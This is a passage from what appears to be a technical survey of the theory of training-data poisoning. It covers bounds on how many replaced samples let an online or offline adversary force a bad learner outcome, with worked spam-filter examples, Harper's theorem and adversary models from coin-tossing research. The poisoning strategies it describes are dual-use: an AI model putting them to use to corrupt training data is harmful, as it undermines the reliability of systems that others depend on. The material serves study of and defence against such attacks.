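An average of 3,035 doesn't rule out an occasional run that needs many more. For a fixed budget, Etesami and colleagues bound the probability of such runs by induction over the samples. An equivalent way to see it is to follow the quantity e^(λK)/M, where K is the number of replacements so far. It starts at 1/μ. When a candidate multiplies M by at least e^λ, the extra replacement and the higher M cancel out, so the quantity does not grow. At any other step it grows on average by at most the average of 1/R′, which Hoeffding's lemma limits to e^(λ²). At the end M = 1, so the average of e^(λK) is at most e^(nλ²)/μ. By Markov's inequality,

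P(K ≥ k) ≤ (1/μ) e^(nλ² − λk).

Choosing λ = k/(2n) makes the right-hand side (1/μ)e^(−k²/(4n)), which equals δ when

k = 2√(n ln(1/(μδ))).

For a million samples and μ = δ = 1%, this is 6,070 replacements, twice the offline budget. (The last line of the original proof multiplies two logarithms that the theorem adds. The calculation above gives the sum.) Etesami's seminar abstract, *Algorithmic concentration of measure and transport*, describes such results for Hamming distance as "almost optimal".

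So far we have assumed that the adversary knows the running probabilities exactly. To use the multiplicative rule in practice, the adversary must estimate them with a small relative error, which takes many training runs when M is small. If M is one in a billion, the adversary has to train about a billion models to see the bad event once.

The algorithm therefore includes an abort step. If the running probability falls below μe^(−τ), for a suitable number τ, the adversary gives up and makes no further replacements. This rarely happens. The logarithm of M changes by at most λ at each kept sample and falls by at most λ²/2 on average, while replacements only raise it. A version of Azuma's inequality then limits the probability of ever aborting to

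n · exp(−(τ − nλ²/2)²/(2nλ²)).

With the λ that minimises the average, setting τ = ln(1/μ) + √(4 ln(1/μ) ln(2n/δ)) reduces this to δ/2, leaving the other δ/2 of the allowed failure probability for estimation errors. The abort threshold μe^(−τ) is then at least μ³δ/(2n), so the number of models needed to estimate a running probability above the threshold is polynomial in n, 1/μ and 1/δ. For a million samples and μ = δ = 1%, the threshold is about 7 × 10^(−13).

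By the complete theorem, an online adversary can force any bad event with confidence 1 − δ, using at most a constant times √(n ln(1/(μδ))) replacements and time polynomial in n, 1/μ and 1/δ. If μ and δ are no smaller than a fixed power of 1/n, the time is polynomial in n alone. The existence proof also covers much rarer events, such as events with probability μ = e^(−√n), for which the number of models in this attack grows faster than any power of n.

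### Why simpler searches fail

Etesami and colleagues prove that making random changes within the budget and testing the results can take exponential time, in the worst case, to find a bad training set close to the honest one. The adversary therefore retrains on thousands of random continuations instead.

In their hard example, the training set is n fair bits, each of which counts as a vote for or against the bad outcome. Which bit value counts as a vote for it is chosen at random for each position, and the adversary does not know the choices. The bad event occurs when at least half the votes are for the bad outcome, so its probability μ is about 50%.

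With a million bits, a typical losing set is about 1,000 votes behind. Each correct flip gains two votes, so an adversary who knows which bits to change needs about 500 flips. If an adversary instead flips 3,035 bits at random, most of the gains and losses cancel, and the margin typically moves by only about 110 votes. The probability of gaining 1,000 votes this way is less than one in 10^18. Random flips would have to affect a large share of the data to make such a gain likely.

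The theorem covers every non-adaptive search, in which the adversary lists all its candidate training sets before testing any. If the list has polynomial length and every candidate differs from the honest set in at most n^(1−c) positions, for some constant c > 0, then there is a bad event with μ = 50% for which the list contains no bad training set for a constant share of honest draws.

An adversary that tests only training sets within its budget gains nothing by choosing each test based on earlier results. Every result is "not bad" until the search succeeds, so the adversary could have written down the same list of tests in advance. An efficient general attack therefore has to test training sets with far more replacements than the budget allows.

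The step-by-step attacks measure how much the current sample matters by averaging over many random continuations. A single random continuation is useless as a poisoned set because it differs from the honest training set in nearly all the later positions. In the voting example, the average shows which value of the current bit favors the bad outcome.

These lower bounds apply to an adversary who can only train and test models. An adversary can usually get more information about a real learner. Someone who knows that the mail filter counts labels can work out the replacements without training anything, and someone attacking a neural network can use its gradients, which show how small changes in the data affect the model. So the theorems rule out a simple search that works on every learner, but particular learners may be much easier to attack.

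### What polynomial time means here

The running time counts each test as a basic operation, and in poisoning each test is a complete training run. For the whole attack to take polynomial time, the learner must run in polynomial time and the adversary must be able to check the bad property efficiently. An error on one chosen input is easy to check, but an overall error above some limit is harder because the adversary can only estimate it from test examples. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody allow for this by guaranteeing an error of only 99% of the limit.

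Polynomial time can still be impractically long. For the additive attack, the stated running time is of order n¹²ℓ/(μδ)⁵, where ℓ is the number of bits that describe one sample. With a million samples, n¹² alone is 10^72. This figure was not optimised, and a rough estimate for the multiplicative rule is much lower. With μ = 1%, λ is 0.3%, and estimating a probability of 1% with a relative error of about 0.3% takes some ten million training runs. Doing this once for each of a million samples takes about 10^13 runs, before comparing any candidates. At one second per run, that is more than 300,000 years of computing.

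For a small learner with 1,000 samples and μ = 10%, however, the same estimate gives about two million training runs, or half an hour if each takes a millisecond. Comparing several candidates at each step multiplies the time, but the search remains feasible. With the same sample count and μ, the bound on the average number of replacements is 68.

These theorems matter mainly because they limit what defences can achieve. Designers of learning algorithms cannot build a counterpart to encryption, in which bad training sets exist nearby but take exponential time to find, unless the bad event is already extremely rare. The attack as described is infeasible against a large model that costs millions of dollars to train once, so a practical adversary would need a shortcut specific to that model.

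### The open question about Talagrand's inequality

Etesami and colleagues also let some replacements count more than others by giving each position i a weight αᵢ, where the squares of the weights add up to n. The threshold at position i becomes λαᵢ, and the previous bound on the number of replacements becomes a bound on their total weight. The weight αᵢ may depend on the earlier samples, since the adversary has already seen them.

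Talagrand proved a stronger inequality in the 1990s, in which the weight on replacing each sample may depend on the entire training set. For example, a data curator might look at the whole collection before choosing which samples to inspect more closely, and the weights would reflect that choice. An online adversary has to act before it knows these weights. The 2019 paper left open whether an efficient algorithm could match this inequality, adding "if possible at all".

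In *New Algorithmic Directions in Optimal Transport and Applications for Product Spaces*, Beigi, Etesami and colleagues (2025) settled another question from 2019. Here the n coordinates of a point are independent normal variables and changes are measured by Euclidean distance, so an adversary may nudge every coordinate slightly instead of replacing a few. The 2019 algorithm needed a distance of about n^(1/4). The new one needs a distance of order √(ln(1/μ)), regardless of n, and runs in time polynomial in n and 1/μ. The paper calls this an algorithmic version of Talagrand's inequality, but this refers to his inequality for normal distributions, not the one with variable weights.

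Their approach also suggests another way to choose replacements. The algorithm changes an honest draw, one coordinate at a time, into a draw from the honest distribution *given* that the bad event happens, rather than pushing up the running probability. An adversary using this method would always keep a sample that raises the running probability, and would keep one that multiplies it by r < 1 only with probability r. If the adversary draws the replacements in the right proportions, the final training set has the same distribution as an honest one that happened to turn out badly. By Marton's argument, this takes at most √(n ln(1/μ)/2) replacements on average. This is half of MUCIO's bound and equal to the offline bound, but it again assumes exact running probabilities.

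*A Generalisation of the Concentration-of-Measure Phenomenon with Applications to Intersection Problems* (Gillott, 2026) comes closest to the inequality with variable weights. Gillott reveals fair bits one by one. Each bit with the less favourable value gets a probability of being flipped, proportional to how much that bit affects the running probability of reaching the target region. A bit that already has the better value is never flipped. For most strings, flipping the bits independently with these probabilities then leads to the target region almost as often as a completely random string would. Since the flip probabilities do not depend on the weights, the result also holds for weights chosen after seeing the whole string.

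This gives a weaker form of Talagrand's inequality. If the squares of the prices add up to 1 and μ = δ = 1%, Gillott's bound on the total price is about 46,000, while Talagrand's is about 6. The process uses only running probabilities, which an adversary could estimate by sampling, so it might lead to an algorithm. But Gillott proves only that suitable changes exist and does not discuss running time. Finding an efficient algorithm that matches Talagrand's bound appears to be an open problem.

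## What fewer than √n replacements achieve

Forcing a bad event on a training set of a million samples takes thousands of replacements. An adversary who can replace only ten samples cannot expect to force the event, but may still want to know how much a small, fixed number of replacements raises its probability.

The majority filter in the earlier example labels everything spam if at least 5,000 of its 10,000 training messages are spam. When half of all mail is spam, this happens in 50.4% of honest runs. Here √n is 100, and the adversary may replace ten messages.

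### Why the earlier bounds are empty

The first term of the two-step bound, √(n ln(1/μ)/2), is about 59 for n = 10,000 and μ = 50%. With fewer replacements than that, the bound does not rule out an attack that always fails. With 59 to 117 replacements, it guarantees some success, but less than the 50% that the adversary gets without replacing any samples. Talagrand's simpler inequality is no better, since at k = 10 it limits the failure probability only to 198%, and any limit above 100% is uninformative.

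The two-step bound gives 211 replacements for raising the probability from 50% to 99%. That averages about 0.23 percentage points per replacement, but the bound doesn't imply that the gain is spread evenly. It would also fit a learner on which the first 50 replacements achieve nothing.

The step-by-step attacks have a similar problem. Their proofs assume an unlimited budget, show that the adversary nearly always succeeds, and then count the replacements it made. For the multiplicative rule, the average is at most 118 in this example. An adversary with ten replacements usually has to stop partway, which the proofs do not cover. The multiplicative rule may also waste a small budget. When the running probability (the chance of the bad event if all remaining samples are honest) has dropped to 1%, the rule may use a replacement to gain only about 0.012 percentage points.

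### The first replacement

In 2021, Etesami, Gao and colleagues proved that a single replacement is enough to raise the probability of any bad event by an amount of order μ/√n, as long as μ is not too close to 1. They used a simpler version of the additive rule from *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, because every replacement under that rule brings a fixed minimum gain. Until its budget runs out, the adversary replaces an honest sample whenever that sample would leave the running probability more than λ below what the best available sample would give.

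The proof sets λ = μ/√n, which is 0.5 percentage points for n = 10,000 and μ = 50%. Consider first an adversary who follows the rule with an unlimited budget. After every step, the running probability lies at most λ below the best attainable value, so each change falls in an interval of length λ, and the average change is never negative. The argument behind McDiarmid's inequality then limits the probability that the running probability ends at 0 to

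e^(−2μ²/(nλ²)) = e^(−2) ≈ 13.5%.

(Under the old rule, the changes could range over an interval of length 2λ. The corresponding limit was e^(−1/2), or 61%, which is too weak for the next step.)

So the unlimited adversary succeeds in at least 86.5% of runs. In at most 50% of runs, it succeeds without replacing anything because the honest training set already produces the bad outcome. It must therefore replace at least one sample in at least 36.5% of runs.

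An adversary with a budget of one acts the same way up to and including the first replacement, so it also makes a replacement in at least 36.5% of runs. All later samples are honest. Each replacement raises the probability of the bad event by over 0.5 points compared with keeping the honest sample, so the total gain is at least 0.365 × 0.5, or about 0.18 points.

The factor 1/√n comes from how far the running probability must move. It starts at μ = 50% and ends at 0 or 1. Honest changes average zero, so their squares add up to μ(1 − μ) = 1/4 on average. Over 10,000 honest steps, the root-mean-square change is therefore 0.5/√10,000, again 0.5 percentage points. A learner can spread its dependence over all its samples, but it cannot make every sample matter much less than this.

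In a 1993 manuscript, Richard Cleve and Russell Impagliazzo showed that if both outcomes are reasonably likely, a jump of order 1/√n occurs with constant probability. The attack they built on this could not choose the jump's direction, but Etesami, Gao and colleagues show how to choose it. If the large jumps are mostly falls, the adversary replaces the first sample that would cause one with a new draw. If they are mostly rises, it draws a spare sample at every step and uses the spare when that would cause a large rise. This is a second way to achieve the gain of order 1/√n, although the known guarantee shrinks faster than μ when the event is rare.

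### From one replacement to k

Let μₖ be the probability of the bad event under an attack with budget k. To compare μₖ with μₖ₋₁, imagine two adversaries with budgets k and k − 1 who receive the same honest samples. They act identically until the first adversary makes its k-th replacement, which the second cannot afford. At that moment, the first gains at least λ over the second, and neither interferes again. If pₖ is the probability that the run gets as far as a k-th replacement, then

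μₖ ≥ μₖ₋₁ + λpₖ.

The unlimited adversary gives a lower bound on pₖ. It succeeds with probability at least 1 − e^(−2). The successes with fewer than k replacements have a total probability of at most μₖ₋₁, because the adversary with budget k − 1 would have done exactly the same in those runs. All other successes involve at least k replacements, so pₖ ≥ 1 − e^(−2) − μₖ₋₁ and

μₖ ≥ μₖ₋₁ + λ(1 − e^(−2) − μₖ₋₁).

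Each replacement thus closes at least a share λ of the distance between the current probability and 86.5%. After k replacements, at most (1 − λ)^k of the original distance remains. With λ = μ/√n, the gain is

μₖ − μ ≥ (1 − (1 − μ/√n)^k)(1 − e^(−2) − μ).

When k is small compared with √n/μ, the first bracket is close to kμ/√n, so the gain grows roughly in proportion to k. For n = 10,000, μ = 50% and k = 10, the first bracket is 4.9% and the second is 36.5%, so the gain is about 1.8 percentage points.

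The table compares the probability of the bad event guaranteed by the two-step bound and by the 2021 theorem with the exact probability for the majority filter. Both guarantees start from μ = 50%, and the filter starts from 50.4%.

| Replacements k | Two-step bound | 2021 theorem | Majority filter, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 50.2% | 51.2% |
| 10 | none | 51.8% | 58.3% |
| 50 | none | 58.1% | 84.4% |
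| 100 | 28.7% | 64.4% | 97.8% |
| 200 | 98.1% | 73.1% | over 99.9% |

With about 135 or more replacements, the two-step bound gives the stronger guarantee. The 2021 formula cannot exceed 86.5%, so it gives no useful guarantee for an event that is already more likely than that. A smaller λ raises this limit but lowers the gain per replacement.

The adversary can carry out the attack in polynomial time by estimating running probabilities from random continuations, as before. Because the threshold is an absolute difference, the attack still works if the absolute errors in the estimates are small enough, and it needs no abort step. However, for n = 10,000 and μ = 50%, the proof assumes errors of at most 5 × 10^(−9), which would take about 10^16 training runs per estimate to reach by plain sampling.

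With a budget of one, an adversary who sees the whole training set can simply test every possible replacement if each sample can take only a few values. With larger budgets, there are soon too many combinations to test.

### Counting votes is the most robust rule for fair bits

When the samples are fair bits, the exact bound is known. Suppose a bad event is as likely as getting at least t ones in n fair tosses. Etesami, Gao and colleagues prove that an online adversary with k replacements can raise the probability of any such event to at least that of getting t − k or more ones. No better general guarantee is possible, because k replacements add at most k ones when the event is itself "at least t ones". Such a threshold rule is therefore the hardest to attack among all rules with the same μ.

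Five messages are enough to see the difference. Each of the following filters labels everything spam in half of all honest runs:

| Filter | Probability after one replacement |
|---|---|
| Follows the first message | 100% |
| Follows the majority of the first three | 87.5% |
| Follows the majority of all five | 81.25% |

The proof works through the bits one at a time. Under a threshold rule, an adversary who wants ones has no reason to replace a 1, and it does equally well whether it keeps or replaces a 0. Suppose it has k replacements left and needs t ones when it sees a 0. If it keeps the 0, both numbers stay the same, so it wins if the other n − 1 bits contain at least t − k ones. If it replaces the 0, it has k − 1 replacements left and needs t − 1 ones, so it again wins if the other bits contain at least t − k ones.

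Under a different rule with the same μ, the first bit may matter more or less than it does under the threshold rule. If it matters more, the adversary does at least as well by replacing an unfavourable first bit, and if it matters less, by keeping it. Induction over the remaining bits then gives the exact bound. For probabilities in the induction that no threshold rule produces, the proof interpolates between neighbouring threshold rules.

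For ten replacements in 10,000 fair bits, the bound is 58.3%, a gain of 7.9 points. The adversary can get arbitrarily close to this bound in polynomial time, provided μ is at least some fixed power of 1/n.

### Harper's theorem

A theorem published by Lawrence Harper in 1966 gives the exact result for an offline adversary. It implies that if a set of strings is at least as large as a Hamming ball of radius r, then the set of all strings within distance k of it is at least as large as a ball of radius r + k. The strings with at least t ones form a ball of radius n − t around the all-ones string, so the strings within distance k of that ball are those with at least t − k ones.

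Leader (2025) proves the theorem by compression in the lecture notes *Intersecting Families*. The proof splits the set into the strings with a 0 at a chosen position and those with a 1 there, then replaces each part with an equally large set that is as close to a ball as possible. By induction on n, this never increases the number of strings within distance one of the set. Repeating it for different positions leads to a ball, a ball with part of the next layer, or one exceptional set that is easy to check by hand. Applying the result k times gives the version for k replacements.

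Etesami, Gao and colleagues show that an online adversary does as well as an offline one against the worst-case rule whenever μ is the probability of a ball. For any other μ, it needs at most one extra replacement to reach the same target. Such a small difference is surprising, because acting online doubled the guaranteed average budget in the general theorems.

According to *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem* (2018), balls are the only sets of their size with the smallest possible neighbourhood at distance one. *Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube* (2018) adds that a set of the same size whose neighbourhood is close to the minimum must be close to a ball. A learner on fair bits that withstands a single replacement almost as well as the majority filter must therefore be close to a vote count, though at some positions a 0 may be the vote for the bad outcome. Learners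 that rely more on some samples than on others have less of this protection.

### Choosing before the toss

*Some extremal problems arising from discrete control processes* (Lichtenstein, Linial and Saks, 1989) had already shown that threshold rules are optimal against a weaker adversary, a "controller" that steers a random process towards a goal. Before each toss of a fair coin, the controller either lets the coin decide the bit or sets the bit itself, and it may set at most k bits. If the controller sets a bit, it never learns how the coin would have landed, unlike the adversary above.

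If the goal is to get at least t ones, an optimal strategy is to set the first k bits to 1. The controller then succeeds if the remaining n − k tosses give at least t − k ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues prove that a controller can do at least this well for every other goal with the same starting probability.

In the example with 10,000 bits, ten interventions raise the probability from 50.4% to 54.4%. This is half the gain from ten replacements, because about five of the ten bits would have been ones anyway. In training, the controller corresponds to a poisoner who must commit to a sample before knowing which honest sample it will replace.

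Lichtenstein and colleagues also show an early form of the square-root budget. If μ tends to zero as n grows, on the order of √(n ln(1/μ)) interventions are enough to make success nearly certain. This result holds only for fair bits, and their controller has unlimited computing power.

### Between 1.8 and 7.9 points

When a learner is trained on fair bits, an adversary can always gain 7.9 points, and it can gain no more than that against the majority filter, so this guarantee is the best possible. For samples of any kind, including samples that depend on earlier ones, the general theorem guarantees a gain of 1.8 points. That theorem also covers the majority filter, so the best possible general guarantee is between 1.8 and 7.9 points.

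The 2021 proof understates the effect of its attack on the majority filter. At the start of training, turning a legitimate message into spam raises the running probability by about 0.8 points, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the adversary replaces the first ten legitimate messages and gains the full 7.9 points. For other learners, the outcome is harder to calculate. It is not known whether the proof also understates the attack's effect on them, or whether some learner on richer samples is harder to influence than a vote count.

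Choosing the best fixed λ raises the guarantee for ten replacements only slightly, from 1.78 to 1.83 points. Etesami, Gao and colleagues also describe a recursive version, which treats the process under attack as a new process with a higher starting probability and attacks it again with a newly chosen λ. This gives about 1.86 points. Over many rounds, the recursive version can push the probability towards 1 instead of stopping at 86.5%, but its running time is no longer polynomial once k grows with n.

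The exact bound still holds if the last sample can be anything, as long as all the others are fair bits. The same proof gives the probability of "at least t − k ones", so allowing an arbitrary last sample makes no learner more robust than the threshold rule.

Khorasgani, Maji and Wang (2021), in *Optimally-secure Coin-tossing against a Byzantine Adversary*, come within a factor of two for arbitrary samples and a single corruption. Their adversary acts before seeing the message, and they measure the larger of the shifts it can cause towards 1 and towards 0. They need both directions because a rule can be almost immune in one of them. For example, in the coin toss with rare 0s, one such corruption raises the probability of a 1 by only order 1/n.

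Khorasgani and colleagues show that threshold rules minimise the average size of the shift, ignoring its direction, even when messages can be arbitrarily long. An adversary can always achieve at least half of that average in one direction. With 10,000 parties, a threshold rule near 50% moves by 0.40 points, so every other rule with the same starting probability can be moved by at least 0.20 points one way or the other. This bound also holds for an adversary who sees the message first. It is slightly higher than the general theorem's 0.18 points, but the adversary cannot choose the direction.

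The majority filter may not be the most robust learner for every kind of sample. *Estimating Gaps in Martingales and Applications to Coin-Tossing* (2019) considers an adversary who may make one party restart and send a fresh random message. With 10,000 parties, this shifts the majority vote by 0.40 points. The paper constructs a different protocol, with richer messages, that shifts by only 0.25 points, but leaves open whether the parties could run it efficiently. An adversary who replaces messages is stronger than one who forces a restart, so this example does not prove that some learner is more robust than the majority filter, but it makes that plausible.

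The gap also widens as the bad event becomes rarer. These are the probabilities after ten replacements in 10,000 samples:

| Starting probability μ | General guarantee | Threshold rule on fair bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.8% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 14.0% |
| 1% | 1.09% | 1.67% |
| 0.1% | 0.109% | 0.193% |

When the starting probability μ is small, the general guarantee multiplies it by about 1.09, however rare the event is. Under a threshold rule, the factor in this range is roughly 1 plus a multiple of √(ln(1/μ)), so it grows as the event becomes rarer. The 2021 theorem is therefore optimal up to a constant factor only when μ stays above some constant.

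The summary of the poisoning result by Etesami and colleagues is easy to misread because it gives the gain as order k/√n, without the factor μ. Taken literally, this would imply a gain of several percentage points even for an event whose initial probability μ is one in a million. Under a threshold rule, ten replacements raise that probability only to about 2.6 in a million.

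## How much it matters which samples the adversary controls

The general attacks so far let the adversary read each sample, or even the whole training set, before deciding what to replace. A spammer with a hundred accounts has less choice, because the spammer controls only what those accounts send. How much this restriction weakens the attack depends heavily on the learner.

### Before or after seeing the sample

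Cryptographers classify adversaries by when they choose which parties to corrupt. A static adversary chooses before the protocol starts. An adaptive adversary chooses during the run, using the messages sent so far, but must corrupt a party before seeing its next message. Goldwasser, Kalai and Park (2015), in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited*, added the strongly adaptive adversary, who reads the message a party is about to send and then decides whether to change it. The online adversary of the earlier sections is strongly adaptive.

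All three kinds of adversary have counterparts in data collection. Someone who registers accounts before a web crawl begins is a static adversary. Someone who can also hijack accounts during the crawl, after reading what others have posted, is adaptive. A strongly adaptive adversary could be a forum moderator or a data-cleaning contractor who reads each item before it reaches the training set and can swap it for another.

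(The word "static" has a second meaning in machine learning. In ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a static adversary is one who alters a finished data set before training. That adversary may have read every sample first, so it can have more control than any of the three above.)

The coin toss with rare 0s shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a mail filter learns to block a certain scam only if its training set contains at least one example of it. Each of n contributors sends one message, which is an example of the scam with probability 1/n. The bad event, that no example arrives, has probability μ = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%.

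An adversary who reads the messages first only has to replace the scam examples. Their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so there are more than four in only 0.4% of runs. An adversary who must choose first can silence k contributors, but the other n − k must all happen to send something else, which has probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. For a million messages:

| Budget k | Adversary chooses before seeing the message | Adversary chooses after seeing it |
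|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 73.6% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 99.6% |
| 500,000 | 60.7% | nearly 100% |
| 990,000 | 99.0% | nearly 100% |

The middle column is the same for static and adaptive adversaries, because the earlier messages contain no information about who will send the scam next.

By contrast, for the majority filter with spam at 50%, choosing first only halves the gain from a small budget, as in the example with ten replacements.

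### Static and adaptive adversaries

Other processes resist a static adversary but not an adaptive one. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that nearly all multi-round coin-tossing protocols first elect a leader, who then announces the bit. The best of them withstand almost n/2 static corruptions, but an adaptive adversary can wait for the election and corrupt the winner. A data curator would run the same risk by picking one contributor at random and letting that contributor's labels decide which other data to keep.

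Static and adaptive adversaries differ in power even without an election, when every party sends one message and a fixed rule turns the messages into a bit. Miklós Ajtai and Nati Linial found a rule that withstands on the order of n/(log n)² static corruptions, whereas an adaptive adversary can control any such rule with about √n. *Lower Bounds for Leader Election and Collective Coin Flipping, Revisited* (2025) reaches the same n/(log n)² for electing a leader in a single round. These rules combine random messages and are not practical learners, but they show that the √n budget depends on the adversary being free to pick its targets as the protocol runs.

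### Contributors who send many samples

A real contributor may send many samples during collection and react to what others send. An adversary who takes over an account controls everything that account sends from then on, so it makes sense to count contributors rather than samples.

Haitner and Karidi-Heller proved that an adaptive adversary can still force one of the two outcomes by corrupting about √n of the n parties, up to logarithmic factors, in every protocol with any number of rounds. Ben-Or and Linial had conjectured in 1985 that no protocol resists corruption better than majority vote. Goldwasser and colleagues had earlier proved a similar limit for one-round protocols with messages of any length, against strongly adaptive adversaries.

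The attack has two phases. In the first, the adversary looks for a party whose next message could lower the probability of a 1 by more than roughly 1/√n, takes over that party and sends that message. Repeating this either drives the probability of a 1 close to 0, which forces a 0, or leaves a process in which the next message can rarely lower the probability that much.

If they are rare, the adversary pushes the outcome towards 1 instead. It takes over the next speaker with a probability proportional to the standard deviation of the change that speaker's message would cause. When it does take over, it only makes favourable messages more likely. The attacked run therefore stays statistically close to an honest one, which makes the proof work for parties who speak many times.

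This adversary cannot choose which outcome it gets. In a 2024 revision, Haitner and Karidi-Heller added a theorem showing that a strongly adaptive adversary can force any outcome that is not too unlikely at the start, again with about √n corruptions up to logarithmic factors. In the first phase, the adversary waits for a large fall in the probability of its chosen outcome and repairs it.

These theorems describe how the corruption budget grows with the number of contributors, n, but they do not give a usable budget. The formal versions allow on the order of √n (log n)³ corruptions and a failure probability of 1 divided by the 50th root of log log n. For a million contributors, the number of corruptions exceeds a million even without its constant factor, and the failure probability is above 95%.

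### Control that falls at random

Chance sometimes determines which samples the adversary controls. For example, a collector might draw items at random from a large pool, a share p of which the adversary wrote. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017) study a model of this kind in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*. In p-tampering, each sample independently falls under the adversary's control with probability p, so the adversary controls pn samples on average. It may replace each of these with any correctly labelled sample. Seeing the original sample first gives no advantage, because the adversary can draw an honest sample itself and treat that as the original.

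For a yes-or-no event and a deterministic learner, their attack raises the probability from μ to at least

μ + pμ(1 − μ)/(1 − p(1 − μ)) = μ/(1 − p(1 − μ)).

With μ = 50% and p = 1%, this is 50.25%. In a training set of 10,000 samples, the adversary controls about 100 and gains 0.25 percentage points. If it could choose 100 samples after seeing them, it would gain at least 14 percentage points.

No attack can guarantee a gain larger than order p against every learner. For example, if a filter depends only on the first message, an adversary who controls that message with probability p gains at most p(1 − μ), however large the data set. An adversary who could choose which message to replace would need only one replacement. The scam filter, by contrast, resists because the adversary cannot change a share 1 − p of the scam examples.

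Some learners can be far more vulnerable. With 10,000 messages and spam at 50%, p-tampering at 1% raises the probability that the majority filter labels everything spam from 50.4% to about 84%. Because this filter only counts labels, controlling a random hundred messages helps the adversary as much as controlling any other hundred.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also consider an adversary who can only discard a sample and have a fresh one drawn in its place. Earlier work studied this for Bitcoin, where a miner with a share p of the computing power can throw away a block it dislikes. The guarantee is almost the same, μ(1 + p)/(1 + pμ), which is again about 50.25% in the example.

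### Several data providers

When hospitals pool their records, an adversary might control a few hospitals completely or a few clerks in each. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, cover both cases. The adversary picks k of m data providers at the start. Each corrupted provider stays partly honest, in that the distribution of its next sample may differ from the honest one by at most p in total variation distance. Replacing each of its samples with probability p, for example, satisfies this. The adversary can then raise the probability of any bad event from μ to at least

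μ^(1 − pk/m).

Suppose the adversary controls 20 of 100 hospitals and alters half of what each one sends, so pk/m = 0.5 × 20/100 = 0.1. An event with μ = 0.1 then has a probability of at least 0.1^0.9 ≈ 0.126. Full control of half the hospitals raises the probability of an event from 1% to at least 10%. For the formula to guarantee a rise from 1% to 99%, pk/m would have to be 0.998.

To prove this, suppose first that the adversary controls every sample. At each position, it draws a random honest continuation to the end of the training set and checks whether the bad event happens. If it does, the adversary uses the first sample of that continuation. Otherwise it draws again. The resulting training set again has the distribution of an honest one conditioned on the bad event, so every bad training set is 1/μ times as likely as under honest sampling.

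This factor of 1/μ is a product of n smaller factors, one for each sample, equal to the ratio by which that sample changes the running probability. If the adversary controls only some positions, only the factors at those positions count. Suppose the controlled positions are random, and each position is included with probability q, which here is pk/m. Because an arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean, the product of the controlled factors is on average at least (1/μ)^q. The average probability of the bad event is therefore at least μ × μ^(−q) = μ^(1 − q), and at least one choice of providers gives a probability at least that high.

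This argument works whenever q is the same for every position. The adversary may gain control of many positions together, such as all the records from one hospital, whereas the earlier proof for p-tampering required each position to come under control independently. With q = p, the new bound also improves the guarantee for p-tampering, from 50.25% to 50.35% in the example above.

When the adversary controls providers completely, no higher guarantee can hold for every learner, because silencing k of n contributors in the scam filter gives a probability of exactly μ^(1 − k/n). *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018), an earlier version of the work, states a larger gain of (1 − μ)pk/m for errors on a chosen input. With half the scam filter's contributors corrupted, that formula gives 68%, but the true maximum is 61%, so the stated gain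 cannot hold in general.

### The effect on overall error

Control over which samples to replace also matters when the adversary wants to raise a model's overall error. Mahloujifar and colleagues (2017) compare two adversaries who may each replace a share p of the n samples and must label the replacements correctly. The first decides whether to replace each sample before seeing it. A learner that outputs any rule consistent with its data then does at least as well as it would with (1 − p)n honest samples. This is because those honest samples could be drawn in advance and handed out in order whenever the adversary leaves a position alone, so all of them would reach the learner.

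The second adversary picks positions after seeing the samples, and it can make learning impossible. Suppose mail comes in 150 equally common kinds and p is 1%. Each kind makes up about 0.67% of a typical sample, so the adversary can replace every message of one kind. The learner then gets no information about that kind's label, no matter how much data it collects.

Blanc and colleagues study adversaries who can also use false labels. They compare malicious noise, where the corrupted positions are random, with nasty noise, where the adversary picks the positions after seeing the data, and they consider only learners that run in polynomial time. If a learner has to work for every distribution of inputs, the two are nearly equivalent: any class of rules that can be learned under malicious noise at rate η can also be learned under nasty noise at the same rate, with an error higher by roughly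 η. For a single known distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). Some classes of rules can then be learned under malicious noise at rate η, yet under nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate no efficient learner gets even 51% of inputs right. For learners that ignore contradictory pairs (the same input with both labels), the gap shrinks to a factor of at most two.

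An adversary may also follow a fixed rule that looks at individual samples but not the rest of the data set, as a program does when it replaces every scam example it meets. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) showed that such an "oblivious" adversary is as strong as one who reads the whole data set first, if both can only add data.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended this to every type of corruption, for learners that collect far more data than they need and train on a random subsample. Seeing the full data set then barely helps the adversary, so keeping the data secret adds little protection. But to train on n samples and keep the difference in the adversary's success rate to at most ε, the proof requires the learner to collect on the order of n⁴/ε⁴ samples. With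 n = 1,000 and ε = 10%, that is about 10¹⁶ samples, ignoring constants and a factor that depends on the number of ways to alter a sample. Blanc and Valiant also show that some tasks require a polynomial surplus of data, though possibly a much smaller one.

### The same budget under each kind of control

The table compares adversaries who control 100 of 10,000 samples, or 1%. In every case, the bad event has a probability of about 50% before the adversary intervenes, which for the scam filter requires slightly fewer scam examples than before. The third column shows how high the adversary can raise that probability against any deterministic learner.

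| Control | Budget | Any learner | Scam filter | Majority filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sample with probability 1% (p-tampering) | 100 on average | at least 50.3% | 50.3% | 84.4% |
| Positions picked before collection, or one of 100 equal providers (static) | 100 | at least 50.3% | 50.3% | 84.5% |
| Positions picked during collection, before seeing each sample (adaptive) | 100 | at least 50.3% | 50.3% | 84.5% |
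| Positions picked after seeing each sample (strongly adaptive) | 100 | at least 64.4% | over 99.9% | 97.8% |

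## When the learner uses its own randomness

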